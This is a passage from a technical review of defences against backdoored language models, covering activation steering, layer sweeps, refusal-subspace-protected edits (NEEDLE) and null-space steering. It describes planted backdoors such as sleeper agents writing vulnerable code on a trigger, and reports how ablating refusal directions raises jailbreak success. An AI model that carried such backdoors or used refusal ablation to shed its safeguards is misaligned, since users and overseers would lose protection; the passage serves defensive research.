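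The curves may not even show which layer best repairs triggered answers. In the independent re-test of the fixed-refusal backdoor, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR in Llama. But when the researcher graded the replies, layer 11 was best, with about ten times as many good answers as layer 20 and less than half as many refusals.

That implies that only about 3% of answers at layer 20 were good, so the behavioural attack success rate was still roughly 95%, even though ASR had fallen by about 95%.

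By layer 20, the trigger may already have made the model generally inclined to refuse, in which case subtracting the vector there would change only the wording. An earlier edit might prevent this. Whatever the reason, a defender who tunes the layer on ASR alone can choose a setting that is nearly useless.

### A failed attempt on a sleeper agent

Sometimes no tested strength works. In a course project completed in January 2025, another researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason in writing before each answer, then write vulnerable code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise. The researcher tested three steering vectors, one based on code, one on sentiment and one on the trigger word, at three magnitudes each on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

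The lowest steering magnitude had almost no effect, and the highest made the model's replies much less coherent. None of the vectors significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and steering seemed to make it slightly more common on clean ones. Occasionally the model wrote in its reasoning that its goal was now to promote secure code, but in most cases the planted behaviour continued.

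The original Llama model wrote vulnerable code more often when the researcher applied the code and sentiment vectors in reverse. This shows that a vector can influence a behaviour in general without controlling how a trigger produces it.

The researcher took the results as a sign that sleeper agents resist activation steering, but called them preliminary and warned that they might not reflect what the technique can do. The backdoor was less reliable than in the original sleeper-agent experiments, possibly because the model was small and the fine-tuning updated only a small set of added weights. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether the code was vulnerable, and the researcher considered it less reliable than the dedicated analysis tool used in the original work. Testing only three steering magnitudes may also have missed a narrow useful range. Two of the three vectors did not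 come from the trigger, so the experiment is a weak test of the mean-difference method, which has worked on other backdoors.

### Sweeping layers and strengths

Good settings differ between models and backdoors, so a defender has to search for them. This first requires dividing the available prompts into three sets: one for estimating the direction, one for comparing settings and one for confirming the final choice. Each set should contain triggered and clean versions of the same requests, and the last two should also include harmful requests.

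For subtraction, a reasonable first sweep covers every second layer at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. For projection, the defender instead varies where the range of layers starts and ends. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model still works properly. Only strengths below that limit are worth testing in detail. The strength is probably too high if a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or if different prompts start to produce the same output.

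The defender should vary layer and strength together. Raj, who studied behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal rather than backdoors, first chose the layer where steering most affected the behaviour, then looked for a strength that kept the harm to ordinary behaviour acceptable. This saves computation, but it can miss a layer where steering is slightly less effective and does much less harm.

For each setting, the defender needs at least one measure of how well the model recovers on triggered prompts and one of how much it degrades on clean prompts. The share of good answers and the KL divergence are suitable, and both are quick enough to calculate for dozens of settings. The defender can leave slower benchmarks until only a few candidates remain.

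Plotting recovery against damage to ordinary behaviour shows which settings to discard. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In NEEDLE's test, editing layers 1 to 22 matched the all-layer edit on ASR and ATR and did slightly better on capability and KL. The all-layer edit did better only on the rise in harmful responses, by 0.4 points, or three replies, so a defender could reasonably drop it. The choice between the other two ranges depends on how much capability the defender will give up to eliminate the last 3% of attacks, and it is best to set that limit before seeing the results.

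Among settings within the limit, one whose neighbours also perform well is safer than an isolated peak. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that one steering method matched its rivals at its best setting but did much worse after small changes in layer or coefficient. The steering in those experiments was used against malicious system prompts rather than backdoors, but a sharp peak on a few hundred prompts is suspicious in any search.

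#### Confirming the choice on fresh data

The best score in a large search usually overstates the true effect, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose 32 layers all restored 30% of triggered answers, and the defender tested each on 256 prompts. The standard error for each layer would be about 2.9 points, and if the errors were independent, the best layer would on average appear to restore about 36%. Testing every layer on the same prompts makes the errors more similar, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

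Raj measured how often a chosen setting fails on new data. The experiments steered seven behaviours both up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those whose 95% confidence intervals ruled out a loss of more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Raj then kept those settings and repeated the tests on different questions.

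| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Still effective and within the limit on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour barely changed on new data, averaging 0.124 compared with 0.125 on the selection data. Most failures came from the limit on capability loss. Some of these failures may not reflect real damage, because a 1-point limit is strict for tests of this size. If an edit turned 2% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but the confidence interval would still extend to about 1 point below zero. A defender who wants to enforce such a small limit needs more test questions.

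The confirmation should also include tests that were not used in the selection. Raj used three tests to limit the choice of strength, and neither perplexity on Wikipedia text nor the GSM8K mathematics test was among them. With the 3-point limit, the chosen settings increased perplexity by an average of 6.6% and lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

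Raj did not choose new settings when the original ones failed. A defender can, but needs new confirmation prompts to test them, because the first prompts have become part of the search for settings.

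## Keeping the refusal of harmful requests intact

The most serious side effect in the NEEDLE study was a rise in harmful responses, which benchmark scores barely reflected. When Kim and colleagues removed the insult direction from Gemma without protecting refusal, benchmark performance dropped by only 0.26%, but the harmful-response rate rose by 14.01 percentage points, from 47.5% to about 61.5%. That is roughly 105 more harmful answers to the 749 test requests. In Qwen, the same edit raised the rate from 37.4% to 50.2%. A defender who checked only the attack success rate (ASR) and general benchmarks would have considered both edits successful.

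### How far the two directions overlap

The backdoor direction and the directions that carry refusal are not at right angles, so removing one weakens the other. Let b be the backdoor direction, corrected as before so that the clean average has no component along it, and let r be the main refusal direction, both scaled to length one. Their cosine similarity c is the size of b · r. It is 0 if the two are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. If an activation carries a refusal signal of size 1 along r, erasing b leaves

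1 − c²

of that signal. For the insult backdoor, c is 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, so the loss is about 1% and 8%. That seems too little to explain such large increases in harmful responses.

The overlap is much larger if refusal depends on several directions. If these directions are the columns of a matrix R, the equivalent measure is ‖Rᵀb‖, the highest cosine similarity between b and any direction in the subspace they span. Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped, so Rᵀb lists the component of b along each refusal direction. The table gives both measures for the BadNet trigger, averaged over the edited layers.

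| Planted behaviour | Gemma, one direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Stock refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Removing the insult with four directions can erase up to 16% of a refusal signal in Gemma and 35% in Qwen, if the signal lies along the part of the subspace closest to b.

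Adding directions to a subspace can only increase the measure, so some of the rise is automatic. But a random direction in a 2,500-dimensional space typically has a similarity of only about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace, and all the values in the table are well above that. Random directions are a lenient comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two unrelated estimates can both pick up the same high-variance directions. Extending the subspace from four to ten directions adds only 0.03 to 0.11.

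The ranking of the three behaviours makes sense. Replying with an insult may resemble a refusal because in both cases the model doesn't do what the user asked, whereas a model that inserts a fake API key still does.

### Building the refusal subspace

Kim and colleagues found the refusal directions using the backdoored model's replies to harmful requests. They used the WildGuard classifier to label each reply as a refusal or not, then paired 100 refusals with 100 replies that complied with a different request from the same category of harm. The original work on refusal directions compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which mixes the decision to refuse with the topic of the request. Using only harmful requests should reduce this problem.

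At each layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over the refusals and the compliant replies separately, and subtract the second average from the first.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the midpoint of the two averages, and scale the result to length one. This gives the main refusal direction, r.
3. For each of the 100 pairs, calculate the difference between the two replies, subtract the average difference, and remove whatever lies along the midpoint or r.
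4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the three directions along which these 100 remainders vary most.

The columns of the matrix R are r and these three directions. All four have length one and are at right angles to each other, so RᵀR is the identity matrix I.

Some of the variation found in the last step could be unrelated to refusal, since the two replies in a pair answer different requests. But in the intervention test described earlier, erasing only the three additional directions reduced refusals more than erasing r did, and more than equally large random changes did, which suggests that these directions are related to refusal. Kim and colleagues fixed the number of directions at four before running their later experiments.

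Researchers have built refusal subspaces in other ways. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) uses optimisation to search for a cone, a set of directions in which every combination with non-negative weights strengthens refusal. It finds cones with several dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. *EmoRSS* (2026), which deals with false refusals of emotional prompts, starts from a single refusal direction and selects the sparse autoencoder features whose decoder directions are most similar to it. This method may be less suitable for backdoor removal, because features chosen for their similarity to one direction could miss parts of refusal at right angles to it, and most of the insult's overlap is with those parts.

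### Deriving the protected edit

A weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns its input z into an output Wz. The output's component along b is bᵀWz. The simplest permanent removal replaces W with

W − b(bᵀW)

which subtracts this component from every output. It also changes the refusal components of the output by −(Rᵀb)(bᵀWz), which is generally not zero when b overlaps with the refusal subspace.

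NEEDLE looks for an edited matrix W* that meets two conditions:

bᵀW* = 0

RᵀW* = RᵀW

The first condition stops the matrix from writing along the backdoor direction. The second keeps its output along every refusal direction the same for any given input. To satisfy both, take the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace,

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

and subtract along u instead of b:

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

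To check the refusal condition, note that u is at right angles to every refusal direction:

Rᵀu = Rᵀb − (RᵀR)(Rᵀb) = Rᵀb − Rᵀb = 0

so RᵀW* = RᵀW. For the backdoor condition, b has length one, which gives

b · u = 1 − ‖Rᵀb‖² = ‖u‖²

and therefore

bᵀW* = bᵀW − (b · u / ‖u‖²)(bᵀW) = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0

This is also the smallest edit that meets both conditions. Any other edit that meets them would add a change perpendicular to u, which makes the edit larger without removing any more of the backdoor. The formula fails only if b lies entirely in the refusal subspace, because u is then zero.

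#### A numerical example

Suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0), and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. Then u is (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² is 0.64. The table shows what happens to an output of (2, 1).

| Edit | Output | Component along b | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Plain removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Protected removal | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

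Plain removal erases more than half of the refusal component. Protected removal keeps all of it but moves the second coordinate further. The refusal component points partly along b, so to keep it and still bring the total along b to zero, protected removal must push the rest of the output the other way. Even without a trigger, an output of (2, 0), which consists only of refusal, becomes (2, −1.5).

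The size of this extra push depends on the overlap. Plain removal changes the output by the length of its component along b. Protected removal changes it by that length multiplied by

1 / ‖u‖ = 1 / √(1 − c²)

where c is now ‖Rᵀb‖. In the example, the factor is 1.25. At the average overlaps for the insult backdoor, it is about 1.09 in Gemma and 1.24 in Qwen, and for the API-key backdoor it is about 1.02 in both. The factor rises steeply as c approaches 1, so layers with more overlap than average need disproportionately larger edits.

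For the insult backdoor with the BadNet trigger, KL divergence on clean prompts rose from 0.04 without protection to 0.05 with the full method in Gemma, and from 0.17 to 0.22 in Qwen. Protection therefore seems to shift the models' outputs on everyday prompts slightly more, although these figures also include the effect of the correction for drift.

A more limited edit would erase only the output's component along u. It would not change an output of (2, 0), but it would also keep the part of the backdoor that lies inside the refusal subspace. Kim and colleagues do not report testing this.

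### Correcting the drift from layer to layer

Edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones, so the refusal components can drift even though each edit protects them. NEEDLE corrects this drift after editing each layer.

Let h be the activation of the original backdoored model at some layer and token, and h̄ the activation of the partly edited model at the same place. The missing refusal signal is

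d = Rᵀ(h − h̄)

which is a list of four numbers, one per refusal direction. The procedure adds a small matrix ΔW to the MLP's output matrix to put this signal back without restoring the backdoor:

RᵀΔWz ≈ d, with bᵀΔW = 0

Here z is the MLP's internal activation. The refusal directions themselves can't serve as the outputs of ΔW, because they overlap with b. The procedure first applies the protected edit to them:

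V = R − u(bᵀR) / ‖u‖²

The same algebra as before gives bᵀV = 0 and RᵀV = I, so each column of V raises one refusal component by one unit, leaves the other three unchanged and adds nothing along b. The correction is ΔW = VC, where the matrix C converts z into the amount of each column to add.

To find C, Kim and colleagues collected values of z and d from the 200 replies to harmful requests and from 100 replies to clean prompts. They used four tokens from each example: the last token of the prompt and the tokens a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reply. This gives 1,200 observations, which is fewer than the number of values in z, so infinitely many matrices would fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression chooses one by penalising large coefficients:

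minimise Σ ‖Czᵢ − dᵢ‖² + λ‖C‖²

A larger λ gives a smaller and smoother correction that fits the observations less closely. The smaller coefficients should make C less likely to have odd effects on other prompts. Two other types of regression gave harmful-response rates within about 1.3 points of the ridge version.

The correction covers only the four refusal components, so drift in other directions remains. It is also only approximate in Gemma, because the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

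### What each component contributes

Kim and colleagues tested versions of NEEDLE with some of the protection removed, using the Gemma model with the insult and the BadNet trigger.

| Version | ASR | ATR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.26% | +14.01 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.67% | +11.62 points |
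| Four directions protected, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% | +7.10 points |
| Four directions protected, no drift correction | 2.0% | 3.0% | −0.31% | +6.70 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.21% | +5.83 points |

Protecting four directions instead of one helped most, which fits the measured overlaps. The full method more than halved the increase in harmful responses without making the backdoor harder to remove. It worked at least as well in Qwen, where the increase fell from 12.77 points to 3.96 and ASR stayed at about 2%.

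The evidence for the individual steps is weaker. With harmful-response rates near 50%, chance can produce a difference of about 5 points between two independent runs on 749 requests. The full method's improvement of 8.18 points over no protection is well beyond that, but the 4.52 points gained by protecting four directions instead of one is borderline. The drift correction accounts for only 0.87 points, or about seven replies, and the version without it scored slightly better on the benchmarks. These figures suggest that a defender could simplify the procedure by leaving out the correction and lose little, at least for this backdoor.

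The full method still left Gemma with 5.83 points more harmful responses than before the edit. Some refusal may depend on directions outside the subspace, or on the activations that the protected edit pushes the other way. The model's state before the edit may also matter. NEEDLE raised the rate of harmful responses by between 0 and 2.5 points in three further models with the insult backdoor, which were trained on a mixture that included safe refusals of harmful requests.

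### When the planted behaviour is itself a refusal

The stock-refusal backdoor is the hardest case for this approach, because the defender wants the model to stop refusing after the trigger but keep refusing harmful requests. In Qwen, the overlap is 0.86, so about three-quarters of the squared length of b lies inside the subspace that NEEDLE protects. The protected edit therefore has to be nearly twice as large as a plain one (1/√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 1.96). In Gemma, where the overlap is 0.62, it has to be about 1.27 times as large.

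Kim and colleagues also give an overlap of 0.73 for Qwen when they explain why they did not estimate the direction by comparing refusals with ordinary answers. They define 0.86 as a cosine similarity with the four-dimensional subspace, averaged over the edited layers, but they do not say how they calculated 0.73. It may be the overlap for the direction they abandoned, or a squared similarity, since 0.86² is about 0.74. The calculations here use 0.86 because its definition is clear.

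The team made two changes for this backdoor. They estimated b from identical replies after triggered and clean prompts, as described earlier. They also added activations from triggered prompts to the drift correction's regression, using as the target the refusal components that the model has on the same reply after the clean prompt. The correction therefore learns to cancel the extra refusal that the trigger causes, while restoring the refusal that harmful requests should cause.

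In Gemma, refusals caused by the trigger and refusals of harmful requests were fairly separable. Before the edit, triggered activations had refusal components as large as those for harmful requests, but the two groups were far apart along the backdoor direction. After the edit, the triggered activations grouped with the clean ones, while those for harmful requests kept their refusal components. The attack success rate fell to 0% with the BadNet trigger and 6.5% with the Sleeper trigger.

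More of the backdoor remained in Qwen, with ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5%. Accidental keyword matches can't account for much of this, because the same keywords appeared in only 1.5% and 0.5% of replies to clean prompts. Kim and colleagues do not report results from an unprotected edit for the refusal backdoor. Those results would help show how many of the remaining attacks succeed because the edit protects refusal.

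Other results from the study do suggest a trade-off. One of the fine-tuning defences, OSFT, trains the model to give normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger. It cut ASR to 0.5% for all four refusal backdoors, but raised the harmful-response rate by 12 to 19 points. NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9 points. The largest increase with NEEDLE, from 6.8% to 15.9% (about 51 harmful answers to about 119), was in the Gemma model where it removed the backdoor completely. Some of that increase may only reflect the loss of planted refusals, but a defender should still treat a doubling as a warning.

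### Safety losses from benign steering vectors

Directions unrelated to backdoors can also affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. Each vector was a mean difference, and none was meant to change refusal. On plain harmful requests, steering usually moved the harmful-response rate by less than 15 points, up or down. When the requests also included text designed to get around safety training, the rate rose by as much as 57 points and fell by as much as 50.

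The steering vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected responses to one type of adversarial prompt in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. This similarity was a much weaker predictor in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, so it may predict changes in refusal better than changes in behaviour in general.

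The effect also depends on the sign of the overlap. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made models answer more harmful requests, while one that pointed towards it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests probably has a direction that points away from refusal. Subtracting that direction from every activation would then make the model more likely to refuse clean prompts, so the defender would need to watch for false refusals rather than harmful answers.

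*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned only from benign data, to make a model more compliant or better at following a format, also weakened its refusal of harmful requests. According to the paper, steering makes the model more likely to open its reply as if it were going to help, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. Removing a planted refusal also pushes the model towards answering, so it could have the same effect.

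#### Why removing one known refusal direction is not enough

Li and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by removing the refusal direction from each steering vector before using it. This reduced the average change in harmful responses by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest the reduction was small because refusal may involve more than one direction, and because later layers may turn the rest of the vector back into a change in refusal. NEEDLE uses a four-dimensional subspace to address the first problem and a layer-by-layer correction to address the second.

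Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned the harmful part of the vector instead of assuming that it matched a known refusal direction. If v is the steering vector and q is a direction of length one, the cleaned vector is

v* = v − (q · v) q

They optimised q to keep the probability of typical refusal words on harmful requests at least as high as in the unsteered model. They also required that the steering still have its intended effect and that refusals of harmless requests not become more likely. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, across three steered traits and seven test conditions, six of which used adversarial prompts.

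| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The original vectors did much less damage on plain harmful requests, adding 0.6, 1.4 and 8.0 points respectively. A defender who tests only plain requests, as Kim and colleagues mostly did, could therefore miss a weakness that adversarial prompts would expose.

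The limits on the optimisation were essential. For one trait in Llama, the full method left harmful responses 1.6 points above the unsteered level and reduced false refusals by 1.8 points. Without either limit, harmful responses fell to 0.7 points below the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50.4 points, which means the model refused about half of the harmless requests it would otherwise have answered.

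#### One direction or four

Li and Kasneci also tested learned subspaces with two, four and eight dimensions, on one trait in Qwen2.5-7B. None gave a better overall balance than a single direction. Using four dimensions reduced harmful responses by the same amount as using one (6.8 points relative to the unsteered model), but steering was slightly less effective and false refusals were slightly more common. This seems to contradict NEEDLE's results, in which protecting four directions worked better than protecting one.

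The two findings are compatible. Projecting a subspace out of a fixed vector v subtracts a single vector, w = R(Rᵀv). Projecting out only the direction of w would subtract the same vector, because w · v = ‖w‖². So for any one steering vector, the best single direction is at least as good as the best subspace, and extra dimensions don't help an optimiser that searches for that direction directly. The same is true of u in NEEDLE's edit, which depends on R only through R(Rᵀb). But Kim and colleagues estimated refusal separately, rather than searching for the direction that mattered most for their backdoor. The main refusal direction alone missed most of the overlap, and using four directions gave them a better chance of covering it.

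A defender could try the learned approach on a backdoor by replacing the limit on the steering effect with a requirement that triggered prompts get normal answers. The defender would need to choose the safety target carefully. Li and Kasneci used the unsteered model's refusals as their standard, but a backdoored model may refuse too little because the attacker's training weakened its refusals, or too much because the planted behaviour is a refusal.

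## Constraining the intervention to leave clean activations unchanged

NEEDLE's constraint protects four refusal directions, but a backdoor direction can overlap with many other things a model uses on ordinary prompts, and no defender can list them all in advance. A more general approach is to run the model on a sample of clean prompts and require the intervention to change as little as possible on those prompts. Researchers have done this by penalising changes while searching for the direction, by making the intervention vanish on clean activations, and by training the model to tolerate steering. They developed these methods for refusal, jailbreaks and similar behaviours, and none of the studies described below tested them on removing a planted backdoor.

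### Penalising drift during the search

A mean difference shows how triggered and clean activations differ, but not how much harm its removal does. Gradient descent can search for a direction that takes both into account. For a backdoor, the defender would minimise

L(v) = −log p_v(y | τ(x)) + λ KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_v(· | x))

averaged over many prompts. Here p is the backdoored model, p_v is the same model with the intervention, and y is the unedited model's reply to the clean prompt x. The first term is the suppression loss, which is small when the edited model answers a triggered prompt normally. The second is small when the edited model answers clean prompts as before, and λ sets its weight.

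In a simplified case, the direction is fixed, subtraction removes a share a of the trigger's effect, the suppression loss is (1 − a)² and the KL is ½a². If the KL has weight λ, the total loss is lowest at a = 2/(2 + λ), so subtraction removes less of the trigger's effect as λ rises.

| Weight λ | Share removed | Suppression loss | KL, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
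| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The first reductions in KL weaken suppression only slightly, and later ones weaken it much more. A real search can do better than this because it can also switch to a direction that suppresses the backdoor equally well and disturbs clean prompts less. If the KL penalty has a very large weight, the search shrinks a subtracted vector to zero. It can't shrink a directional ablation, so it would instead settle on a direction in which clean activations have almost no component, whether or not that direction is related to the backdoor.

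Wollschläger and colleagues used an objective of this kind in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model answer harmful requests when ablated and refuse harmless ones when added. A third loss, the retention loss, is the KL divergence between the output distributions of the ablated and unablated models on harmless prompts, averaged over the last token of the prompt and the first 29 tokens of the unablated model's reply. The ablation and retention losses each had a weight of 1, and the addition loss had a weight of 0.2. They trained on 1,184 harmful requests and as many harmless ones.

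The table compares the optimised direction with the ordinary mean difference. Since the aim was to remove refusal, a higher jailbreak score means the intervention worked better.

| Model | Jailbreak score, mean difference | Jailbreak score, optimised | TruthfulQA, no edit | TruthfulQA, mean difference | TruthfulQA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
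| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The two directions removed refusal about equally well, but the optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the mean difference. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. In Llama 3 8B, the mean difference lowered MMLU by 2.6 points and the optimised direction did not lower it. In Gemma 2 2B, the optimised direction lowered MMLU slightly more than the mean difference did.

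Wollschläger and colleagues also varied the retention weight for Qwen 2.5 3B. As the weight rose to 4, the harm to benchmarks kept falling and the intervention lost little of its effect, but above 4 the effect dropped sharply. A defender might see a similar threshold with a backdoor, because the model may keep producing a planted phrase until the suppression is strong enough to change its reply. The defender has to find a useful weight with a sweep, as with the layer and the steering strength.

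#### Variants of the penalty

Like the KL figures from Kim and colleagues, the retention loss uses only text from the unedited model. Measuring KL on the edited model's own replies would avoid this limitation, but *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that doing so makes training noisy, because each change to the intervention also changes the text used to measure KL. The paper therefore proposes a more tractable substitute.

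*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) penalises divergence only on words typical of refusals, on the grounds that a full KL would also penalise changes the steering is supposed to make. A defender removing a backdoor wants no change on clean prompts, so they can use the full KL there. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusts an existing steering vector until the resulting model matches the original steered model on the target behaviour and the unsteered model on a behaviour that should stay the same. A defender could adjust the mean difference in the same way.

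An option that takes less computation is to keep the vector's direction and limit only its length. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), which uses steering to shorten a model's reasoning, derives a bound on the KL divergence that an added vector can cause and scales the vector accordingly. This limits the damage but doesn't replace the direction with a less harmful one.

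### Making the intervention vanish on clean activations

Subtraction applies the same vector to every prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead calculate the steering vector from the activation itself:

x′ = x + αΔx

where Δ is a matrix. They wanted models to refuse jailbreaks, so they trained Δ to produce a refusal direction on malicious prompts and almost nothing on benign ones. To remove a backdoor, Δx should be close to zero on clean prompts and close to c on triggered ones, where c is the clean average minus the triggered average.

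The derivation starts with a matrix H whose columns are activations from benign prompts. The requirement is ΔH = 0. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero are the directions along which no benign activation has any component, and together they span the null space. If these eigenvectors are the columns of U, then P = UUᵀ projects any activation onto the null space, and PH = 0. Setting

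Δ = MP

therefore gives ΔH = MPH = 0 for any matrix M. That leaves M free for the other requirement, and ridge regression chooses it so that MPx is close to c on the activations that need correcting.

#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the benign sample contains the activations (2, 1) and (4, 2), and a typical triggered activation is (5, 0). Both benign activations are at right angles to (1, −2), so that direction spans the null space. Moving (5, 0) to (2, 1) takes a correction of (−3, 1), and the map that achieves this is

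Δx = ((x₁ − 2x₂)/5) × (−3, 1)

The fraction is 0 for every activation on the benign line and 1 for the typical triggered one, so it works as a detector inside the map. The table shows the results of applying the map at full strength (α = 1), including to two clean activations that were not in the sample.

| Activation | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, in the sample: (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) |
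| Clean, in the sample: (4, 2) | 0 | (4, 2) |
| Triggered: (5, 0) | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Triggered: (7, 1) | 1 | (4, 2) |
| Clean, not in the sample: (3, 0) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0.6) |
| Clean, not in the sample: (1, 3) | −1 | (4, 2) |

Plain subtraction would have moved the clean activation (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The correction (−3, 1) is not in the null space, and clean activations have components along it. The constraint limits which activations the map changes, but not the direction it moves them in. This could help with a planted refusal, because the correction can overlap heavily with legitimate refusal as long as the trigger also changes the activations in some other way that clean prompts do not.

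#### Results on jailbreaks

AlphaSteer used 14,000 benign prompts, 10,000 from Alpaca (a set of general instructions) and 4,000 from CoCoNot (a set about when models should decline). The regression used 2,000 malicious prompts. With so many benign prompts and only a few thousand dimensions, activations will normally have some component along every direction, which would leave no null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero, with a threshold of 0.6, which apparently means the lowest 60%. Clean prompts then receive a small correction instead of none.

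The researchers tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. The utility score is the average of four tests: one of following instructions, one of answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, and two of solving mathematics problems. The defence rates below are averages calculated from the seven individual results, because the averages the paper reports for Llama do not quite match those results.

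| Model | Attacks refused: no steering | AlphaSteer | Plain refusal vector | Utility: no steering | AlphaSteer | Plain refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 93% | 100% | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 97% | 100% | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 98% | 99% | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the protection and avoided nearly all of the damage to ordinary behaviour. Each mathematics score comes from only 100 questions, so the tests could miss losses of several points, but the difference from the plain vector is far too large to be chance. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that also take images.

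#### When triggered and clean activations share directions

The map can change a triggered activation only if that activation has a component outside the span of the clean activations. If the clean sample in the example had also contained (3, 0), the clean activations would have spanned the whole plane, so P would have been zero and the map would have left the activations of every prompt unchanged, triggered or clean.

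The failure is more gradual when the null space is approximate. If most of the trigger's shift lies along directions that clean prompts use heavily, little of it survives the projection, and M has to multiply the remainder by a large factor to produce a full correction. The same factor magnifies whatever remains of clean activations after the projection. The ridge penalty discourages such large factors, but then the correction is too weak to stop the backdoor. Treating more eigenvalues as zero preserves more of the trigger's shift but also changes clean activations more.

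Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, avoid this kind of cut-off. They look for the activation that reaches the desired alignment with the target direction at the lowest cost, where a change d costs

dᵀΣd

and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over a sample of activations. Movement along heavily used directions is expensive and movement along rarely used ones is cheap, but no direction is forbidden. They report less degradation on unrelated tasks than with standard steering. Unlike AlphaSteer's map, this cost does not by itself spare clean prompts. It only makes each change less disruptive.

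Both methods control activations at the point of the edit, but later layers can undo some of that control. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean-difference direction, yet ablating either direction still weakened the other in later layers. Adding a loss that penalised this interference across the first 90% of layers gave them directions that barely affected each other. A defender using a null-space map should therefore also check the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and edited models.

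#### When the training prompts are too narrow

If the benign sample is narrow, the map can change harmless activations outside the sample. In the last two rows of the example, it partly corrects one harmless activation as if it were triggered and pushes the other in the opposite direction. Training would not reveal this, because the drift on the sample is exactly zero.

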